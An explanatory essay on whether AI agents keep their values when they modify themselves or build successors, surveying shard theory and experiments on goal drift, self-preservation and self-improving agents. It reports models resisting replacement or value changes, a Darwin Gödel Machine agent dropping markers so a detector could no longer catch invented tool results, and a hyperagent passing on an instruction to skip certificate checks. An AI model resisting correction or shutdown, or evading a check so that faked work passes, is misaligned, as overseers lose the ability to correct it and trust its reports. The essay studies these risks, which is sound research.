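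Turner says an AI can reasonably expect to understand its successors if it understands its current values, how they will activate in future situations, its own concepts and how training updates it. These conditions are demanding, and an AI that met the first two would already have solved much of the problem. Tests on an isolated copy are easier to carry out, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. If the parent tested its copy only on tasks without deadlines, it could miss a drop in honesty under deadlines.

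A readable goal would help most when the successor has a new design, because such a successor doesn't automatically inherit anything. The parent could write the goal into the new system or use it as the training objective. A parent without one could instead judge examples of the successor's behaviour and train it on those judgements, much as people do with language models. (Training a successor on the parent's own outputs may also pass on some of the parent's traits.) The parent's judgements would vary with context, though. If it graded the examples under a deadline, it might reward the successor for hiding failures.

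Turner contrasts an AI that modifies itself with people who try to develop minds with architectures completely different from their own. An AI that chose a new architecture for its successor would lose some of its advantages over us. None of the three methods strictly requires a stored utility function, but an AI without a readable goal has to rely more on its own judgement the less its successor resembles it.

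### Whether training produces a fixed goal

If training tends to produce agents with a fixed goal, the problems with varying weights may be temporary. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a 2022 post by the blogger nostalgebraist about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), questions this assumption. It describes an assumed "wrapper", an outermost process that controls the rest of the agent, decides which of its abilities to use, and has a fixed goal that nothing inside the wrapper can change. The goal need not be consistent, so an agent with inconsistent preferences that never changed could also have a wrapper.

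The post accepts that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but points out that this doesn't explain why training would produce one. Without a wrapper, humans became much more capable than other apes, and we often allow or even welcome changes in our goals. The theorems about realistic and updateless agents have the same gap, because they start with an agent that has one *u* and so can't show whether training will produce such an agent. The human example is weaker evidence about the long run, because humans have had little ability to edit their own minds.

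Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) tries to fill this gap. Let *R* be the function that training uses to score the agent. Shards can do well in familiar environments by pursuing substitutes for *R*. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering parcels might learn to head for the loading bay, which works until it enters a building whose loading bay is closed. Ruthenis argues that if the training environments are varied enough, every substitute will fail in at least one of them, and only an agent that explicitly pursues *R* will do well in all of them. Training would also remove any other goals, because pursuing them would use up resources in environments where the agent had few to spare.

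Ruthenis regards shards as a real stage in the development of agents, and doesn't reject shard theory. On this view, training moves agents towards a wrapper, but the process may stop partway, as it did with humans.

A commenter objects that Ruthenis conflates how the agent organises its motives with what it is motivated to do. A clever agent with some other fixed goal could work out what training rewards and score just as well, so training couldn't distinguish it from an agent that pursued *R*. An agent could also escape further updates by no longer exploring or by breaking out of training. The commenter suspects that the argument is circular, since "varied enough" seems to mean varied enough to produce an agent that pursues *R*.

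In reply, Ruthenis argues that an agent in highly varied environments can't store a suitable habit for every situation, so it needs a way to generate new ones. Training would tend to build a generator that at least approximately served *R*. But Ruthenis no longer commits to a fixed wrapper, and allows that the generator could emerge from the shards.

This more modest argument is plausible, and it bears somewhat on tiling because choosing a successor is often a new situation. But it doesn't show that the agent's weights will stop varying, because *R* may also vary with context. If developers rewarded our parent for care in unhurried tasks and for speed under deadlines, and it applied the same standards to successors, its two choices could be exactly what it was trained to make. More varied training wouldn't remove the inconsistency unless *R* were consistent about successors.

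### Whether agents would give themselves a fixed goal

An agent might instead acquire a fixed goal by modifying itself. Rob Bensinger, answering *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, compares an agent whose goals change over time to several agents fighting over resources. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice wants to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, and both waste effort if each keeps undoing the other's work. They may prefer to become a single agent with a compromise goal. Bensinger says all the temporary versions of an agent whose goals change will tend to agree that stability is best, though they will disagree about whose goal should be the stable one.

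This fits the two-disposition example fairly well. Under each set of weights, the agent would most like to make its own choice permanent but would accept a good enough compromise. The argument assumes that each version of the agent cares about what happens when the other is in control. Another answer to the same post warns that the link between stability and a goal function is "very much not a theorem". Its example is a satisficer, which accepts any good enough option. A satisficer can approve a successor like itself, although it may also approve other kinds.

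Pope questions whether values are separate and fixed, and describes them as closer to a continuous range, in which different values are strong in different situations and new situations can change the range itself. An agent in an unfamiliar situation might actively want a new value. Suppose someone with ordinary values against stealing and killing has to choose between charities. Those values don't help much, so the person considers utilitarianism, which is useful for comparing charities but conflicts with the older values in familiar cases. The person can then modify utilitarianism, limit it to certain decisions or reject it.

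An agent like this could approve a successor with new values while protecting most of its old ones. The protection would depend on finding the conflicts in advance, which gets harder as the successor's situation becomes less familiar. Pope allows that agents may become more coherent, and thinks that sufficiently rational parts of an agent should agree on a joint policy that makes it act as though it had a utility function. Udell similarly describes shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent with limited capacity. So the main supporters of shard theory disagree with Ruthenis less about whether agents become coherent than about how they do so and what values they end up with.

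Some go further and argue that strong coherence is unnatural even for very capable agents. On this view, evolution and training both produce values that depend on context, and an agent with such values wouldn't replace them with one fixed utility function because it would lose most of what it cares about. One test is whether we would take a pill that turned us into expected-utility maximisers, and many of us would refuse.

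Critics reply that we might accept smaller pills. People often wish they could weaken a desire that interferes with their other aims, and a long series of such changes could make someone much more coherent, even if they never wanted coherence for its own sake. Defenders answer that each value's influence depends on context, so no group of values is permanently strong enough to take over. Both replies seem reasonable. The large pill is a good objection to a crude utility function that omits much of what a person values, but one the person had worked out carefully might be more appealing. The small pills carry the same risk as those in the slower Gandhi story.

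Language models learn from texts that express the values of a great many people. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argues that these values can't be reduced to a single utility function. The prompt affects which values guide an answer, so a model's answers to different prompts can imply inconsistent values. Heylighen considers this an advantage. When an animal hears a twig crack, fear can suddenly override whatever was guiding it, and competing concerns generally keep any one of them from going to extremes. A model that considered only one function would lose this flexibility and would face far more possible consequences than any computer could evaluate.

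This seems a fair description of how current models behave, but the point about computation doesn't rule out a fixed goal. A chess program can't evaluate every continuation either, and it still plays to win. An agent could use learned habits to decide which options to consider, then compare them by one standard. Flexibility is also less clearly an advantage when an agent is choosing a successor. A deadline can affect our parent much as the cracking twig affects the animal, but the parent's choice may last long after the deadline.

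The question was still open in March 2026, when someone asked *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* One commenter replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, and that these models aren't maximisers. But the commenter expected more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximisers by default, perhaps after a competition among their goals. The person who asked had already wondered whether shard theory was only meant to describe an intermediate stage, since one of its usual claims is that the shards that plan will seize power.

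### The worry about reflective stability

A different criticism is that shard theory neglects reflective stability, which is roughly an agent's tendency to keep its values once it has examined them and can change them. Researchers have long known that people don't have utility functions. Some saw this as a problem because a utility function was the only form of value they knew an agent would want to preserve and build into other agents. These critics don't know what an agent with another form of value will want in the long run, and they object that supporters of shard theory haven't said how they would make the long-run outcome good.

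One reply is that many agents made of shards will adopt a utility function chosen to serve the values they already have. An agent that loves dogs and diamonds wouldn't knowingly adopt a function that led it to fill the universe with tiny objects that merely counted as dogs and diamonds. Critics answer that the shards may be too simple to predict this, or that competition may force the agent to choose before it is ready. A function that served an AI's shards might also be bad for people.

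Another reply is that an agent's values shouldn't become completely fixed. People usually think it is good to be able to revise their values, and an agent that always preserved its values would also resist correction. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us which revisions the agent would accept. For instance, the parent agent in our example doesn't have fixed values, and it accepts the productive successor when under a deadline.

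One researcher gave up utility functions *because* of reflective stability, and favours a type of updateless agent that can strictly prefer a random mixture of two options to either option by itself. An agent that maximises expected utility would never have this preference, because the mixture can't be worth more than the better option. So concern about stability doesn't automatically favour a utility function.

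The criticism overstates what a utility function provides, because the hedonistic agent has one and replaces it at the first opportunity. But the critics are right that shard theory has no theorem like the one about realistic agents. Proving one would first require specifying how the shards' bids combine. The theorem might then show that certain values keep enough weight whenever the agent chooses a successor. In our example, honesty would do so if its weight always stayed above 29%.

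## Experiments on whether language models hold and protect goals

Shard theory doesn't specify how a network's dispositions combine into a decision, but researchers can measure some of the resulting behavior. Language models are a useful test case because nobody gives them a stored utility function. If they still rank outcomes consistently, stick to goals and object to changes in their values, then the conclusions of the informal argument don't depend on having such a function.

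### How consistent models' preferences are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes by replying only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because a model might favour whichever option came first, they also swapped the order and combined the answers.

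They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The function gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and predicts how often the model will choose *x* over *y*:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time, rising to about 98% if the averages are 3 and 0. The better the function predicts choices it wasn't fitted to, the closer the model comes to having an as-if utility function.

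Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. The largest models had preference cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. Random answers would produce cycles in 25%. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

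Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities of larger models from their internal activity, using a linear probe, a simple statistical tool. A probe can detect information that a model does not use when it chooses, so this result does not establish that the models store a utility function.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models' measured utilities also motivate them. It gives a model the same open-ended task but varies whether success leads to an outcome the model ranked low or one it ranked high. If the utilities worked as incentives, the model should do better work for the outcome it prefers, but the paper reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. An as-if utility function fitted to a model's answers to direct questions may therefore poorly predict how the model would train or select a successor.

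The questions may also make preferences look more complete than they are, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a decisive answer to a forced question doesn't show that the model would give anything up to get the option it picked.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the idea of a single ranking. It reports cycles that no single ranking can explain, and finds that a mixture of several rankings often predicts new choices better. Suppose a model uses one of these three rankings each time it answers, each equally often:

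- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined choices form a cycle. This is compatible with the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found, because one ranking can predict most choices correctly and still fail systematically on the rest.

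Larger models may not always be more consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether models' preferences stay coherent as the details of a statement vary. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' answers vary when researchers repeat a question about values, though the answers cluster around a common core.

The most detailed challenge is *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026). They gave five models the same choices either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The study covers more than 1.2 million decisions. In the part that follows Mazeika and colleagues' method, each model made 122,500 choices between 50 outcomes.

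The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. Rewording mattered less than context. When Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, and changing the wording did so in 10%.

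Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read. The distinction matters little for predicting which successor the model will approve. In the earlier example, a parent approved the candid successor only if its weight on honesty was above 29%. Suppose the ratio between its two weights varied by the same factor of 2.47. A parent's honesty weight could then fall from 80% in one context to 62% in another, and it would still choose the candid successor. If the weight instead fell from 40% to 21%, the parent would switch to the productive one.

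So these models have an approximate as-if utility function, especially within one context. It can predict their choices between outcomes that differ greatly, such as saving a life and owing money. It is much less reliable for close trade-offs between values, but the theorems about updateless and realistic agents assume that a single ranking determines those choices too.

### Whether models stick to a goal they have received

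Developers usually give a language model its goal in a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to such a goal over a long task. They had each of four models run a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each model then received news articles and emails favouring the other goal, none of which told it to switch.

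The main measure of goal drift compares the share of its budget that a model puts into the right stocks with and without this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

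In a harder test, the system prompt told the models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. In the hardest runs, however, it sometimes failed to sell a few of the wrong stocks it already held.

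Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, the models drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, the models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests models drift because they imitate their own earlier behaviour, not because the goal is far back in the text. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive.

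Some of these models stopped acting on their goal even though the system prompt stated it in plain English throughout. This resembles the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff warned about with write-protected goals, except that here the behaviour changed without anyone modifying the system.

Newer models drift much less, except when they take over from a model that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the investment task with several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had each model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across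 the investment tests.

These handovers are a simple case of succession, in which the second model inherits a goal and a record of what the first model did. The record influenced many of the models too much. To preserve its goal, a parent would therefore need to consider what its successor will read as well as what it values.

In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters edited the system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning showed a strong ability to switch, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The models that kept pursuing profit seem more likely to have been continuing a pattern than protecting a goal, since they had no chance to prevent the edit and may not have noticed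 it. But Menon and colleagues can't rule out that these models chose to ignore the new goal.

Models also drift towards values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding models a rule to follow over a series of 12 tasks, and ran each condition ten times. One rule put speed above security by requiring the model to skip a repeated security check. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule. With these comments, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the speed rule to breaking it every time by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule put security first and the comments favoured speed.

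This is some evidence that a learned disposition can outweigh an explicit goal, but the result isn't general. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly obeyed both rules in this test, and in another test Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy. GPT-5 mini was also acting on a value, not protecting that value from change. It could value security in code highly and still not object to retraining that made it value security less.

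The results on goal drift therefore mostly show trained habits, including continuing whatever the model seems to have been doing, and don't show a general drive to protect goals. They also involve goals given in a prompt, and Arike and colleagues recommend further research on whether goals from training behave the same way.

### How models respond to proposals to change them

Mazeika and colleagues tested more directly whether models prefer to keep their values. They took pairs of outcomes in which a model preferred the first and described a future in which it would prefer the second. They measured whether the model disliked this reversal more when its current preference was stronger. This tendency increased with model size. The informal argument predicts this tendency for an agent that judges the future by its present standards, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models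 actively resisting changes to their values.

Even this preference can depend on the context. Trhlik and colleagues included preventing changes to an AI among the outcomes they tested. For six of the seven world regions they asked about, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A model like this does not value its own continuity consistently across contexts.

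Some models have acted to keep training from changing their values. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on self-preservation as weakly positive and notes that it is sensitive to how researchers design the scenario.

How researchers describe a successor also affects how often models resist it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models oppose their own replacement. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the same model reduced resistance by 8.7 percentage points in standard models and 16.5 points in reasoning models. Calling it a competitor increased resistance by 5 points. These models seem to respond partly to whether the successor counts as themselves, whereas according to the informal argument only its goals should matter.

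Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed what five open models count as themselves by training them on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Each model had five versions, which learned to identify with their weights, running process, model family, goal and preferences respectively. The weights version, for example, learned that it ends when no copy of its weights exists. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements, and so contained no instructions to protect anything.

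In the first test, someone proposed to end or replace one of these five things without affecting the model's performance. In a later test, the model had built a more capable successor and could train it as the model's own continuation, make it put the model's instructions first, or have it follow the human operator. Hao and Ho collected 64 answers per scenario from each version. The table gives averages over the five models:

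| What the model learned to identify with | Increase in rejecting the end of that thing | Successor continues the model | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | 4% | 96% |
| Weights | 45 points | 11% | 85% |
| Running process | 52 points | 10% | 86% |
| Model family | 27 points | 48% | 43% |
| Goal | 8 points | 44% | 46% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 43% | 41% |

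Resistance fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposed change affected something a version did *not* identify with, whereas a general drive towards self-protection should have raised it. Models that identified with their family, for instance, became more willing to have their goals replaced. The smallest increase in resistance in the table is for models that learned to identify with their goal, the case closest to goal-content integrity.

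What the models protected also fit their self-descriptions. Those that identified with their weights were more likely than the original models to reject deleting every copy of those weights. But they approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, and only 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. Bostrom expected something similar of software that can copy itself, but he based this on the software's goals, and these models had learned only a statement about what they are.

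The result of another test fits the informal argument better. The original models had to decide whether a successor would keep their preferences or get different ones, with no backup of the original remaining. They chose to keep their own preferences about 98% of the time. However, none of the options left the choice to the operator. When the earlier test offered a successor that followed the operator, the same models chose it 96% of the time. They may have a mild preference for passing on their values, which they set aside when they can defer to people instead.

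These are choices in imagined situations, so we don't know whether the effects would carry over to real tasks. We also don't know how stable the effects are, because Hao and Ho trained each version only once. But the experiment shows that a small amount of training can produce or redirect resistance to change without giving a model any new goal. If a deployed model objects to modification, we can't conclude from this alone that it is protecting a goal.

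*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of every model's runs, usually from the first revision, and in some runs they lasted through more than 100 changes. This resembles tiling, but it concerns only the models' stated values. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary through more than 100 revisions, and a blind judge couldn't tell its changed versions from the ones before. Assigned values may be less durable, since *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports that performance differences between agents with different assigned values shrink about threefold when the agents are allowed to rewrite those values.

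### Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

A model can influence its successor without choosing to. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, a "teacher" model prompted to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters remove anything that refers to owls and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then develops a preference for owls too.

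According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses a little algebra. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and let θ + *d* be the teacher's weights after a small change *d* that gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *JᵀJd*. The overlap between this step and *d* is

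*dᵀJᵀJd* = |*Jd*|²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any topic tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights, including the part responsible for the owl trait. If the two models started from different weights, the difference between them would include much more than the trait, and the argument would not apply.

Blank and colleagues studied what the student learns. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, and adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, can shift its behaviour in a particular way. They found that the prompt to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar one. Removing the student's vector eliminated more than half of its preference for the animal. The vectors were also specific to each model. Applying OLMo's own vector for a trait made it worse at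 predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

A shared starting point now seems to help transfer a lot without being necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many small models on a teacher's numbers and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference. When teacher and student started from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, and the median increase was only 0.8 points. Chance alone would produce far fewer such cases, so preferences do transfer between these models, though the effect is usually tiny.

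Sharing a starting model matters less when the student gets a richer training signal. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in a related set of tests, pairs that shared a starting model had no consistent advantage. This transfer is less surprising, though, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When they removed the animal names' probabilities from a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply.

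*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes the same effect for traits more complex than a favourite animal, including an ability to count letters. The student reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for the original model and 48.8% for the best steering vector, so a single vector probably can't account for everything that students learn this way.

Subliminal learning matters for tiling mainly because it lets a successor pick up its parent's unidentified dispositions from training data, much as it would from a copy of the weights, even if the parent has no motive to pass them on. It is therefore not evidence of a drive to protect goals. It transmits unwanted dispositions as readily as wanted ones, and a developer who checks only the text of the training data could miss them.

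The copying is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up traits similar to its teacher's, such as a preference for a related colour. A parent that relied on this process to make its successor honest might get only something close to honesty. It would have even less control over a successor with a new design, because the numbers experiments suggest that very little passes between models that don't share a starting point.

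## Systems that already modify themselves or train successors

In most of the theorems, one agent decides whether to approve a possible successor. Researchers have built systems that rewrite their own code, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. In practice, though, the system that proposes a change rarely makes the final decision to adopt it.

### The Gödel machine

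The self-rewriting design closest to the theory is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with one program for acting in its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows about the environment, and its utility function. This is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life, at time *T*:

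*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The search looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

*u*(make the rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program)

A Gödel machine rewrites its software when it finds a proof that the change is better according to its current utility function. The change can replace any of the software, including the utility function itself. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi applies much the same standard when he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

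In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's asteroid example, an agent that settles for any improvement saves 1,000 people and then shuts down. Schmidhuber's rule partly avoids this because it compares switching with keeping the present program, which includes continuing to search. If further searching has a 10% chance of finding a plan that saves a million people, continuing saves an expected 100,000 lives. A machine whose axioms are true then can't prove that switching to the 1,000-person plan is better.

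Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal for this reason, but the theorem only compares making a rewrite with waiting for the search to find another. If the search is too slow to find anything else before the asteroid arrives, a rewrite that saves 1,000 people counts as globally optimal, even if a much better plan exists. The machine also has to prove something about what its own search would achieve. If it can't, it doesn't change its program and may still be searching when the asteroid hits. The Löbian obstacle makes such proofs even harder when the rewritten machine will also act on proofs.

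The Gödel machine has a stored utility function, but it can rewrite itself into a successor that has none. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. What remains could be a short program that presses a lever and contains no representation of reward, which would make it more like the tic-tac-toe table than like the original machine.

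*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reported that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine, and proposed judging changes by their observed effects on performance instead of by proof. Later systems have mostly done this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a kind of self-improving program is equivalent to the Gödel machine when someone supplies its axioms and utility function from outside as read-only data. Making the utility function read-only seems to rule out Schmidhuber's option of replacing it.

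### Replacing proofs with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, judged changes by coding tests. Their agents are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The model's weights never change. The agents edit the code around the model, which includes its prompts, its tools and the order in which it works. The system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps:

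1. An outer program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a successor.
4. The outer program tests the successor on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
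5. If the successor runs and can still edit code, the outer program adds it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system hadn't used during the run. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

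Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Progress in that version soon slowed, so the successors seem to have become better at making further successors.

Step 5 matters because, in the best agent's line of descent on SWE-bench, a successor twice scored lower than its parent. A parent that approved only successors scoring at least as high as itself would have ended that line. A Gödel machine might have accepted the lower-scoring successors, because the utility of a rewrite includes the value of the later rewrites it makes possible.

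Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. They instead rate an agent by the combined scores of its descendants. For example, an agent that solves 40% of the tasks but whose descendants average 55% could rank above one that solves 50% but whose descendants average 45%. They prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, researchers can only estimate it from the descendants they have produced so far.

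### A goal outside the agent

Pu and colleagues divide self-improvement into four stages: diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating the proposal and implementing it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent diagnoses and proposes, and the outer program, which the agent can't edit, evaluates. The theorems about approving successors concern the evaluation stage.

The goal of the whole system is easy to identify because the outer program calculates it as a benchmark score. But the parent doesn't need to share this goal or approve of its successor. It only has to propose changes when the outer program prompts it. Every successor also uses the same language model with the same weights, because nothing in the system can edit them. The experiment therefore can't test whether the model would protect its learned dispositions from change.

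An outer program that scores every version on the same tests can catch a loss of coding ability before small errors compound over many generations, which is an advantage over letting each agent choose its successor. The program is much less likely to catch changes in anything the tests don't measure.

The agents can also interfere with the evidence behind the score. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop a language model from faking tool use. The model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything, and once it invented a set of passing tests. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to its record of each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

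One agent scored 1.67 out of a maximum of 2 through changes that reduced the problem of the model inventing results. Another scored 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had stopped adding the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could therefore go on inventing results without being detected.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found this kind of gaming more often when the code was visible. The agent may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, and the outer program would have rewarded the change whatever the reason for it. Unlike the hedonistic agent, which replaces its own utility function, this agent left the scoring rule unchanged and altered what the rule was measuring.

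### Systems that edit more of themselves

Some related systems give the agent more control. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which patches its own code, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools while working on a software problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a coding agent in which the version with the best test results takes over the job of improving the system, though that version is still selected by an outside score.

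*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding. The original system relied on self-modification being a coding task, so an agent that got better at coding should also have got better at modifying itself. An agent that gets better at marking essays, for example, doesn't necessarily get better at modifying itself. A hyperagent therefore has one part that does the task and another that can modify both parts.

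Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which a hyperagent passed on a security flaw. Web software normally checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Some of the benchmark tasks used certificates that failed this check, so the hyperagent's modifying part added a standing instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They still did so after further rounds on a benchmark without the misleading tasks.

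The clean benchmark presumably gave the system little reason to remove the instruction. Indifference is enough for either a flaw or a safeguard to tile. To get later versions to drop a flaw, developers have to know about it and use tests that penalize it.

### AI's part in building new models

Companies also use AI to build their main models, and the successors have new weights as well as new code. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) says this involves AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems.

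Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, engineers have to approve this code. The figure covers new code at Google generally, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the work of building Gemini models. Writing most of a model's code would also be different from deciding what the model should value or whether to release it.

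It is hard to say who the parent is in such a process. A current model may write some of the training code, an engineer approves it, and the training algorithm then sets the successor's weights. The engineer's approval may be weak evidence of the successor's dispositions. Suppose a model writes a program to remove poor-quality text from the training data, and the engineer confirms that it runs correctly and removes plenty of spam. If the program also tends to remove text in which people admit mistakes, the successor might become less candid, though neither the model nor the engineer chose this.

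A model could therefore influence its successor a good deal without ever evaluating it. The theorems about approval don't cover this kind of influence.

### Written specifications

Some companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. The goals in these documents are readable, but they are outside the network. A company can use the same document to train a model with a completely different architecture, where learned dispositions are hardest to pass on.

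Keeping a specification's text the same doesn't guarantee that successive models will have the same values. Suppose the specification requires a model to report its failures honestly, and the people or models that grade its answers tend to reward a candid tone. The next model may learn to sound candid while leaving out its worst mistakes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised this problem about write-protected goals.

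A language model can also do the grading. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by written principles, and developers use its judgements in training. This is closer to the theorists' picture, since one model helps to shape another by applying a stated goal. But the developers choose the goal and can rewrite it between generations, and the grading model need not hold the values it applies. It could also interpret the principles differently in different contexts, just as our parent judged differently under a deadline.

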